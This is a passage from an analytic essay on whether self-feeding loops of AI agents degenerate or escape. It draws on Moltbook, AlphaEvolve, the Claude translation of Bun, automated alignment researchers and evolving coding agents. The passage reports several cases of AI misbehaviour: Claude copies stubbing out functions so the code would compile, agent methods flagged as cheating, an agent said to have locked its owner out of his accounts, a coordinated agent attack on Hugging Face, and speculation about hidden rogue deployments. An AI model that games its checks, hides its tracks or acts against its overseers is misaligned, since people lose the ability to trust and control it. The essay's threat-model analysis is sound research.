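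Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports. The site is still running. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame collected 24,538 posts and compared the viral phase with June to September:

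| Share of sampled posts | Viral phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
| Mentioning consciousness or existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Mentioning Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| On engineering of agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| On security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

The range of authors narrowed a great deal, while the subjects became more practical. Popular posts in September discussed, for example, whether an approval given to an agent should expire. The topic figures are rough because Exame sorted posts by keywords, and a few prolific accounts could explain much of the change. One of them averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. Exame could not tell whether the site had exempted such accounts or stopped enforcing the limit.

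Someone who predicted in February that the network would decay into repetition would have been about half right. Religious and philosophical discussion faded and a handful of machines came to write most of the posts, but the site was still active eight months later.

### Watching while it is harmless

Mowshowitz thought it was good that people could see all this "while it is Mostly Harmless". He expected some damage, almost entirely to users who had given an insecure agent access to their own accounts. Samuel Hammond, who writes about technology policy, called the site's security flaws bad but was grateful that they raised awareness "while the stakes are relatively low". The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* described the results as a sign of things to come.

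None of them inferred that large networks of agents are safe. Mowshowitz thought Moltbook refuted the idea that people can let everything happen and expect it to work out. On the rehearsal view, weakness is valuable because it lets people gather information with little harm, but that benefit is lost if nobody uses the information.

When people accused Karpathy of exaggerating, he distinguished between those who look at the current point and those who look at the current slope. He agreed that the site was a "dumpster fire" and told people not to run the software on their own computers. His claim was about large networks of autonomous agents in principle, as the agents become more capable and more numerous.

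Two people can agree on the current gain of such a network (the point) and still expect very different futures if they disagree on how fast it grows (the slope). If the gain is 0.15 now and doubles every four months, it passes 1 in about 11 months, but if it doubles every two years, it takes about five and a half years. Moltbook gives a rough estimate of the point, but one episode cannot give the slope, and Karpathy did not derive one from it. Measuring the slope would require repeating the experiment with newer agents under similar conditions, which is hard on a site whose users, rules and spam filters keep changing.

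### When a rehearsal is informative

A harmless failure is a useful rehearsal only if it has the same mechanism as the dangerous case. Moltbook's ordinary security failures fit this condition well. OpenClaw agents read text from strangers and could access private data and send messages out. Platformer adds that their persistent memory lets an attacker plant fragments that seem harmless on arrival and only later combine into an instruction. The site's archive contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection, text written to make an agent obey a stranger, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity. The open database exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. A more capable agent with the same permissions would have the same weaknesses, and a thief could do more with it.

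Moltbook was a much poorer rehearsal for agents that organise themselves. If people started the alarming posts, the episode is mainly evidence about people. The message that failed to spread is more relevant, but what it implies depends on why it failed. If the agents recognised it as spam, better models might resist it even more reliably. If they instead forgot the instruction, a better memory would remove the brake. We can't tell which explanation is right just from the message dying out. Crawley and Tanaka's model also suggests that a larger network might have behaved differently.

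People also have to be able to see the failure and establish what happened. Moltbook's posts were public and mostly in English, which made the site far easier to study than agents that exchange messages inside a company. But readers can't tell from a public post who wrote it. The Center for AI Safety reports the story of an agent whose owner asked it to "save the environment". It allegedly spammed the site, locked its owner out of all accounts and had to be unplugged. Mowshowitz guessed that somebody had set this up as a joke and then lost control of it. As long as nobody knows which parts are true, engineers can't use the story to judge whether their own off switches would work.

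Finally, there has to be time to act before the dangerous version arrives. Moltbook closed the hole in its database within hours of hearing from Wiz, and Li's paper appeared about two weeks after the site launched, but general rules for what agents may do on the internet take longer. If it takes a year to understand a failure, agree on a remedy and install it, a gain of 0.15 that doubles every four months would pass 1 about a month before the remedy is in place. With a doubling time of two years, there would be more than four years to spare. Whether the rehearsal was worth having therefore depends on how fast the gain grows, which Moltbook did not measure.

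### False confidence and the last warning

A harmless outcome may be worse than uninformative, because people may take it as proof of safety. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment. The first is that networks of agents are safe at any level of capability, and the second is that they are harmless now but will become dangerous later. The chance that nothing terrible happens on a site like Moltbook in 2026 might be 99% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second. A harmless outcome would then raise the probability of the first hypothesis only from 50% to about 51%.

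Ten independent trials of this kind would raise it to 60%. But ten sites full of the same weak agents are not independent, since they would all be harmless for the same reason. A long run of harmless episodes can feel like mounting evidence even though those after the first add very little. Exaggerated alarms make this worse, because people who remember that the frightening screenshots were fake have a reason to dismiss the next ones. A fabricated post doesn't show that agents would never write one like it.

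The rehearsal view also assumes that warnings will keep coming until somebody acts on them. Ajeya Cotra questioned this in August 2026, after helping investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. She called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one, because future groups of agents could hide their tracks better and AI companies could mask the problem without fixing it. She also thought that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a covert group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company against its wishes.

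Her first reason directly challenges the rehearsal view. If the skill that makes a failure serious also helps agents conceal it, then failures become harder to see as they become more informative. Her second reason depends on human choices, since a law requiring companies to report incidents, or outside investigators with access to the records, could keep warnings visible for longer.

Cotra offered this as a personal judgement and was not sure whether another equally clear warning would come. She also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, but she gave no scale for measuring that distance. The six-month estimate is easier to test, at least in part, because researchers could try to measure whether agents have the necessary skills by the end of February 2027. Failing to find a rogue deployment by then would be weak evidence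 against the estimate, since she expects the deployment to be hidden.

### The argument that safety makes failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, start from a different picture. A climber four feet above the ground asks for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will fall sooner or later. Chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

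1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Common decency: if one expects an action to make things go worse, one should not do it.

It follows that one should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people find its conclusion absurd. They invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise they would give up. They do not extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel or locking a door does not make the underlying danger grow over time.

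A small model shows how the argument works when the date of failure is uncertain. Let h be the chance of failure in any year in which none has yet happened, and let the harm of a failure start at 1 and grow by a factor g each year. The expected harm of the first failure is

h + h(1 − h)g + h(1 − h)²g² + … = h / (1 − g(1 − h))

as long as g(1 − h) is below 1.

| Chance of failure per year | Growth in harm per year | Expected harm of first failure |
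|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.4 |

Cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 40% doubles the expected harm if nothing else changes. The measure delays failure by half a year on average, but it also makes very late failures more likely, and these rare failures account for most of the expected harm. In the last row, the same measure also slows the growth in harm, and the expected harm falls below its original level. The effect of a safety measure therefore depends on whether it only postpones failure or also changes how much harm a failure can do.

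If the yearly risk falls to a third while harm grows by 50% a year, the total expected harm has no finite value. But harm may have a maximum, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that if it does, their reasoning applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall would be fatal. After that, another year without failure gives people another year of life without making a later fall any worse.

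### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. One group, the optimists, rejects the premise that failure is certain. Optimists have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because safety measures that only reduce the number of disasters lead to a longer wait and a worse disaster at the end.

Cappelen and colleagues counter that every safety measure passes through some fallible bottleneck, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch, which limits how reliable the measure can become. They also think safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a dartboard target gets harder to hit as it shrinks, while causing damage requires no such precision. If AI helps both sides equally, chance fluctuations will at some point favour harm.

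These are reasons to expect failure, but they do not make it certain. Suppose the risk is 10% this year and halves every year after that. It never reaches zero, but the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. The bottleneck argument matters because, if it is right, the risk cannot keep halving. If the risk never falls below 2% a year, the chance of failure passes 50% within about 35 years and approaches certainty in the long run. An optimist therefore has to explain how the risk could keep falling, or how the dangerous period could end, which is possible if people stop building more powerful systems.

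Those who favour mitigation accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. They reject the premise that more power at first failure means a worse outcome. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. They add that mitigation can spread out the dates of failure, which raises expected harm when harm accelerates over time. In the model above, with harm growing by 50% a year, a failure after exactly two years does 2.25 units of harm. An even chance of failure now or after four years has the same average date but an expected harm of 3.03 units.

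They concede, however, that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if the climber goes higher as a result. Handles would make a fall less likely, and she could also grab them to slow one. Many precautions for agents resemble handles more than chalk. If an agent can spend at most $100 and cannot create accounts, mistakes are less likely and do less damage when they happen. Such a limit fails only if the agent becomes able to get around it, so it too may be a capability-dependent brake.

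Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues say holists challenge the comparison premise, but they also describe holists as agreeing that safety makes the first failure worse. Holists deny that a worse first failure makes the world worse overall, so they are challenging the second premise.

Some holists argue that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh even a catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider that calculation too speculative to rely on. Other holists point to harms that can be prevented along the way. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be on the town, which is larger. They argue that the case of AI is less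 clear, because nobody can be sure that the final catastrophe will come whatever people do. A very powerful AI might ignore humanity, for example.

That answer is in tension with their first premise. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so they can consistently hold that some failure is certain while the end of humanity is not. But the possibility that an AI will ignore people altogether is also a reason to doubt that it will kill 10,000 of them.

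The holists closest to the rehearsal view argue that a climber learns little from a mild fall but changes her methods after breaking an ankle. Safety measures that lead to a more serious first failure might therefore prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. This assumes that the climbs do not affect each other, which anyone who expects people to learn would deny. In the extreme version of the holist argument, one severe failure ends all climbing forever, while a mild one would not. Cappelen and colleagues say they find this version somewhat naive but have no knock-down argument against it.

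Supporters of the rehearsal view bet instead that people can learn enough from failures that hurt hardly anyone. Such failures may also create false confidence, which counts against this view. If Moltbook left people reassured, the learning holist is right that some failures are too mild to be useful. Even so, it would be better to study the mild failures properly than to wait for a severe one.

### Early failure and small failure

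The climbing argument doesn't support the claim that AI failures will stay small, because its second premise is that they get worse as AI grows more powerful. Someone who trusts loops to stay harmless expects the climber never to get far off the ground, while Cappelen and colleagues expect her to keep climbing until she falls. By their definition Moltbook was not a failure at all, and even the early failure they would prefer to a later one kills 10,000 people.

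On their premises, degeneration could work like chalk. Suppose it stops most loops of agents from doing harm today, while developers keep making the underlying models more powerful by other means. The first loop to escape degeneration would then run on a much more capable model. In the small model, this is the move from the first row to the second, where a lower yearly risk doubles the expected harm. If degeneration also slows the growth of power, for instance because models cannot improve by training on their own output, the result may be closer to the third row. The same test applies to inability arguments in general, since a weakness that postpones harm is worth less if it does not slow the growth of power.

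Accepting the premises does not commit anyone to removing the brake and hoping for an early disaster, because there is a third option besides giving the climber chalk or withholding it, which is to ask the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible consequences of their argument. Both would limit the height of the climb, which neither the chalk nor a brake on individual loops does by itself.

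## Whether one loop that does not degenerate is enough

Degeneration can stop almost every loop and still fail as a protection, just as almost every lottery ticket loses but somebody usually wins. Evidence that loops tend to degenerate describes the typical loop, but critics argue that safety depends on the most successful loop that anyone runs.

The difference between the typical loop and the most successful one can be enormous because activity compounds. Suppose that 9,999 loops have a gain of 0.5 and one has a gain of 1.1. The 9,999 loops produce about two events each, counting the first, or about 20,000 in total. If the remaining loop survives its early rounds, it produces more than that in its 104th round alone. The average gain across all 10,000 loops is still 0.500 to three decimal places, so somebody who measured only the average would not notice the loop that grows.

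### The chance that at least one escapes

Let p be the chance that a loop escapes degeneration, and N the number of loops. If the loops are independent, the chance that all of them degenerate is (1 − p)^N, and so

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

If each loop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10% with 1,000 loops, about 63% with 10,000, and above 99.99% with 100,000.

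To keep the chance below 1% with 10,000 loops, p would have to be about one in a million. Experiments on loops are far too small to establish a rate that low. If 300 loops all degenerate, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no escapes in 300 loops about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million loops, all of which would have to degenerate. Kong and colleagues mostly ran three conversations per model and condition, which can show what closed conversations usually do but is too few to show whether one in 10,000 behaves differently.

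### When loops fail for the same reason

The calculation depends heavily on the loops being independent, and real loops are not. Many run on the same few models, and if closed loops degenerate because nothing outside corrects them, they all share that cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a common flaw stops every loop, and that without the flaw each loop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. The chance of at least one escape then falls from 63% to about 6%. Running more loops cannot raise it above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw stops them all.

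This is less reassuring if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 already allows for the flaw. For the overall rate to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 loops must escape when the flaw is absent. The chance of at least one escape is then almost exactly 10%, and without the flaw there would be about ten escapes instead of one.

When loops share a flaw, the same fix can work for all of them. Once one developer has opened a closed loop by adding a good test, anyone else can copy the design. The 90% figure would then apply only to loops whose developers had not added such a test.

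### AlphaEvolve

Developers have already built loops that stay productive. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve improves programs by editing versions it wrote earlier. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Language models read some of the earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores the new version, then stores it in a database used to build later prompts.

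The scoring function supplies the external signal. In a mathematical problem, it checks whether an object has the required property and measures how good the object is. For Google's data centres, a simulator tested scheduling rules against records of past workloads.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise go unused.

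Feeding the output back contributed to this success. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the models the same starting program every time, the system did worse on both problems they tested, matrix multiplication and sphere packing. If the loop had been degenerating, restarting from the same program should have done better.

The system relied heavily on people for direction. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems behind the new constructions and advised on how to formulate them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. The user typically supplies the scoring function, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and the method works only on problems that a computer can score.

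AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small case of an AI system improving the production of its own successor.

The gain from a single round, measured in computing, can be far above 1. In a fleet of a million machines, a saving of 0.7% would free 7,000 of them, or 168,000 machine-hours a day. A search that tested 5,000 programs at 100 machine-hours each would recover the computing it used in three days. But no schedule can recover more idle capacity than there is, so the next round will usually find less. People also decide what to do with the freed machines. For the loop to run away, it would need a continuing supply of large improvements and some way to use the freed machines to find more.

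Such loops are no longer confined to one company. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and can run on models anyone can download. Wider access increases the number of productive loops and makes it less likely that one flaw stops them all.

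### The translation of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he ran about 50 loops over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections.

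The reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have shared the writer's blind spots. External feedback came from the Rust compiler, which at one point reported about 16,000 errors, and from Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the old and new versions.

Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May every test passed on all six platforms. The translation added about a million lines of code and cost around $165,000 in model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand.

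He works for the company that sells the model, so independent checks are useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which supports the claim that the new Bun is in everyday use. The project was not unique, since Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a single month, but a list of successes doesn't show how often such projects fail.

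The loops didn't run smoothly by themselves. About two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began interfering with one another's changes. Later, when Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. These would have let the code compile without translating the program. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. For most of the 11 days he read the outputs and corrected the loops whenever he found a fault.

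Even with these corrections, the translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust kept a step in the debugging version of Bun but omitted it from the released version, which broke live updates of web pages for some projects. The loop could correct only the errors its checks detected, as the earlier results on imperfect verifiers would suggest.

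Eleven productive days refute the claim that self-feeding coding loops always degenerate quickly. But the work was a translation job with a natural end, so it is weak evidence about whether a loop could keep finding useful things to do for a year.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes closer to automated AI research. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten "alignment failures" out of small open models, working on each failure separately. The failures included deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

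In each round, an agent reads what the others have tried, proposes a training method and writes a short paper describing it. It then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scores the result and posts it on a shared leaderboard. A run lasts up to 48 hours. The agent starts every round in a fresh session with a file of notes, so its conversation does not keep growing like those in Kong and colleagues' experiments.

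The external signal came from three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 0% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is zero, so agents cannot score well while neglecting a benchmark.

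The best score rose during the run for all ten failures. The top method also beat the untrained model in all ten cases on an additional benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. General ability declined more than the paper's word "preserved" suggests. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These losses passed the check because it rejected only drops large enough to be statistically clear.

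According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed only 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Picking the highest of many scores tends to inflate the result, even if no method is better than the others. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The additional benchmark makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement.

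The loops kept improving even though the agents' ideas were narrow. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas stayed level or declined slightly while scores kept rising, so loss of variety by itself is a poor sign that a loop has stopped improving. The narrowness supports the assumption of correlation, since agents running on the same model mostly chose the same approach. On two of the failures, however, they switched to a different type of training once it worked better.

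About 74% of the methods trained the target partly on its own output. The losses that lead to model collapse could not build up over generations, because each method was a new attempt to train the original target. The evaluator also rejected attempts that did obvious damage.

People chose the failures, selected the benchmarks after inspecting examples by hand, and wrote the rules. Their research ideas mattered less, since the agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need expert guidance for this type of work. The agents still need somebody to build a trustworthy measure of success, and no such measure exists for alignment failures that nobody has yet recognised.

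In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The external signal was weaker here because the audit uses language models to question the target model and grade its behavior, but the agent still kept working toward its goal throughout.

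Loops like this are cheap. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 per agent per hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $9.6 million, plus the cost of the graphics processors. A large AI company could afford that, so the N in the calculation is plausible.

### From escape to catastrophe

AlphaEvolve, the Bun translation and the alignment researchers all escaped degeneration, and none caused a disaster. To become catastrophic, a productive loop also needs a harmful direction, enough resources and people who respond too slowly. Suppose again that 1 loop in 10,000 escapes degeneration, and that 1 in 100 of those meets all three conditions. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one catastrophic loop.

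| Number of loops | Independent loops | With a 90% chance of a flaw that stops all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6% |

The further conditions make a large difference, but a hundredfold increase in the number of loops cancels it. The share of escaping loops that meet all three conditions, set here at 1 in 100, is also easy to underestimate. If each condition held independently in one escaping loop in five, all three would hold in one in 125. But people tend to give more money and less supervision to loops that work, so ample resources and slow responses are likely to occur together. If all three held in one escaping loop in 20, the first entry in the table would rise from 1% to about 5%.

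The bigger problem is that the assumed escape rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too low for loops with a good external signal, given that the alignment researchers made progress on all ten of their tasks. Suppose that half of 10,000 well-designed loops stay productive. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, fewer than one in 500,000 of the productive loops could meet the further conditions. Degeneration would then contribute almost nothing to safety, and nearly all of the protection would have to come from control over what loops aim at, what they can use and how quickly people can stop them.

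In the cases above, people supplied that control by fixing the number of agents and choosing the goals. An external signal does not ensure that a goal is good, because a scoring function can reward a harmful result as easily as a useful one. Even when the goals were harmless, a monitor flagged 39 of the alignment researchers' 1,601 methods as cheating, although none of these became a reported result.

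A fast response is harder to guarantee than a limit on agents. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of Bun code a minute. If a careful reader managed a line a second, about 22 people would have to read continuously to keep up. Sumner relied on automated tests and samples of the output. That is reasonable for a translation, but it would be a weak defence against a loop whose output was designed to pass inspection.

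### Harms that take one loop and harms that take many

A single loop is enough when one success does lasting damage or spreads by itself. An agent might delete records that nobody had backed up, or discover a serious weakness in common software and publish it. It might also introduce a fault into a component that many other programs use. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, so an undetected error in one translation of its code can reach many computers. If a loop can start copies of itself, all the later loops can come from one escape.

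Other harms require volume or cooperation. One agent posting rubbish is a nuisance to a forum, but thousands can make it unusable or overwhelm its moderators. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, cooperating agents spread only once there are enough of them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents kept up a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for three days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents could not have achieved their goals individually.

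Groups of agents may also behave worse than their members would alone. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss part of the danger.

Correlation has opposite effects on these two types of harm. Keep the overall escape rate at 1 in 10,000 and suppose that a harm needs ten escapes at about the same time:

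| 10,000 loops | At least one escape | At least ten escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 90% chance of a flaw that stops all of them | 10% | 5% |

Ten escapes would be extremely unlikely if the loops were independent, but if they tend to degenerate because of a shared flaw, ten escapes are quite likely when that flaw is absent, since the expected number is then ten. A company that runs all its loops on one model therefore lowers the chance that at least one escapes but greatly raises the chance that many escape together. Spreading the loops over several unrelated models has the reverse effect. Which is safer depends on whether the company has more to fear from one successful loop or from many.

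## Whether selection favours loops that escape collapse

The calculations so far used a fixed share of loops that escape degeneration, but selection could raise that share. Suppose that 1 loop in 10,000 stays productive, that copies behave like their originals, and that people copy productive loops twice as often as stalled ones. The ratio of productive to stalled loops then doubles every round. After 14 rounds, about 62% of all loops are productive, although no single loop has improved.

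This would undermine premise 1, that loops tend to degenerate, only if the copies behave like their originals. Degeneration is a reason to doubt that they do.

### What selection needs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to web browsers. Browsers that added tabs and pop-up blockers gained users, rivals imitated them, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

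Whether a trait becomes more common also depends on how well copies preserve it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) divides evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to the fidelity of copying. The Price equation, which Hendrycks also relies on, expresses this for the average value of a trait z:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

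Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures what copying adds or loses.

Suppose one loop has a quality of 10 and another has a quality of 6, so the average is 8. People make three copies of the better loop and one of the worse, and discard the originals. If copying were perfect, the average would rise to 9. If each copy loses one point, the average stays at 8, because the loss cancels the gain from selection. People who disagree about whether loops will degenerate or improve disagree about which effect is larger, and the answer can differ from one kind of loop to another.

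### Who or what selects

Developers select among loops when they drop those that stall and rerun those that finish. They can also repair a loop before copying it, as Sumner did during the Bun translation when he changed the reviewers' instructions. Repair makes this process much faster than biological evolution, which depends on useful mutations arising by chance.

Users select designs and prompts by sharing the ones that work for them. *Agents with agency* (2026), an opinion piece by a software developer, describes how the basic design of OpenClaw, the agent software behind most of Moltbook, spread to other frameworks. The developer enjoyed setting up his own OpenClaw agent, but using it felt like work and he hardly touched it again.

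Selection can happen without a person watching. Autoresearch keeps a change if it lowers the validation loss, and AlphaEvolve stores many scored programs to build on.

Text can also spread without anyone judging it useful, if reading it leads people or agents to repeat it. *Agents with agency* argues that an agent's memory files could carry such text from one session to the next, but includes no measurements. There are measurements for the Moltbook message that included a request for agents to copy it, and that message died out when seven bots stopped posting it.

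### How accurate copying has to be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a pattern. He was studying self-copying molecules, but the calculation applies to any pattern made of separate elements. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies it to evolving computer programs.

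Let σ be the pattern's copying advantage, meaning the number of copies it leaves for each copy left by an altered competitor. Let N be the number of elements in the pattern and p the chance of an error in each. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^N. If altered copies never change back into the original, the pattern persists when

σ(1 − p)^N > 1, and so N < ln σ / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln σ / p

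With a tenfold advantage and a 1% error rate, the maximum length is about 230 elements. At that length only one copy in ten is free of errors, which cancels the advantage. The table gives the approximate maximum length in other cases.

| Copying advantage | 1% errors | 0.5% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| 10 times | 229 | 459 | 2,301 |
| 100 times | 458 | 919 | 4,603 |

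Halving the error rate doubles the length of pattern that can persist. A pattern that spreads ten times faster than its rivals would have to spread a hundred times faster to get the same gain. Whether a long pattern survives therefore depends far more on how accurately it is copied than on how fast it spreads.

For example, suppose agents pass on a message in their own words, and each sentence has a 5% chance of losing its point. With a twofold advantage, the message can be at most about 13 sentences long. This limit doesn't apply if agents copy the file exactly. But exact copying doesn't help if nobody makes the copies, which seems to have been the problem with the failed message on Moltbook.

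Some errors are also harmless. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* replaces the accuracy 1 − p with 1 − p + pλ, where λ is the share of harmless errors. In the case with 1% errors and a tenfold advantage, the limit rises from 229 to about 287 elements if a fifth of errors are harmless, and to about 2,300 if nine in ten are. According to the paper, only limited increases are plausible for RNA. Larger increases might be possible in language, because many changes of wording leave the meaning intact.

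Eigen also noticed a paradox about the origin of life. A short molecule cannot encode machinery for correcting errors, but without it molecules have to stay short. AI loops do not face this paradox, because computers already copy files almost perfectly, and compilers and tests can reject many faulty changes. The threshold is a serious obstacle mainly where a model has to regenerate a pattern, as in a conversation or in training on another model's output.

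### Losing a pattern and dying out

The activity around a pattern may continue even when the pattern falls below Eigen's threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the error threshold, beyond which a population loses its favoured type, from the extinction threshold, beyond which the population disappears.

Suppose an agent starts three copies each round and then shuts down, and 30% of the copies are exact. Each original leaves only 0.9 exact copies on average, so the original design dies out. But if every altered agent starts two more altered agents per round, the total number of agents still grows without limit. The gain stays above 1, and the agents that spread are altered versions that nobody designed. Evidence that a pattern degenerates is therefore not enough to show that a loop that grows by copying will stop.

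*Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* finds that copying fidelity has an upper limit as well as a lower one in a changing environment, because a population that copies itself without error cannot adapt.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests both problems on language models that reproduce with inherited variation. Selection made the models better at copying themselves, but most mutations were lethal. Copying a large model by teaching a new one takes a lot of resources and loses much of what the original knows. Copying its weights avoids this loss, but a model that copies itself this way can reduce its mutation rate to zero and stop evolving. The paper concludes that large, capable models are not on course to evolve this way. But most of its experiments used small models, and the only full language model it tested was among the smallest available.

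That conclusion applies to models whose variation has to come from copying errors. A developer can avoid the difficulty by copying files exactly and having an agent change them deliberately.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, which evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The language model inside the agents stays fixed, so evolution can change only the surrounding code, such as the agents' tools and working methods.

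The process starts with one simple agent. In each round, a program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children. The parent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The resulting child attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

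After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The second test, Polyglot, uses shorter exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
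| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
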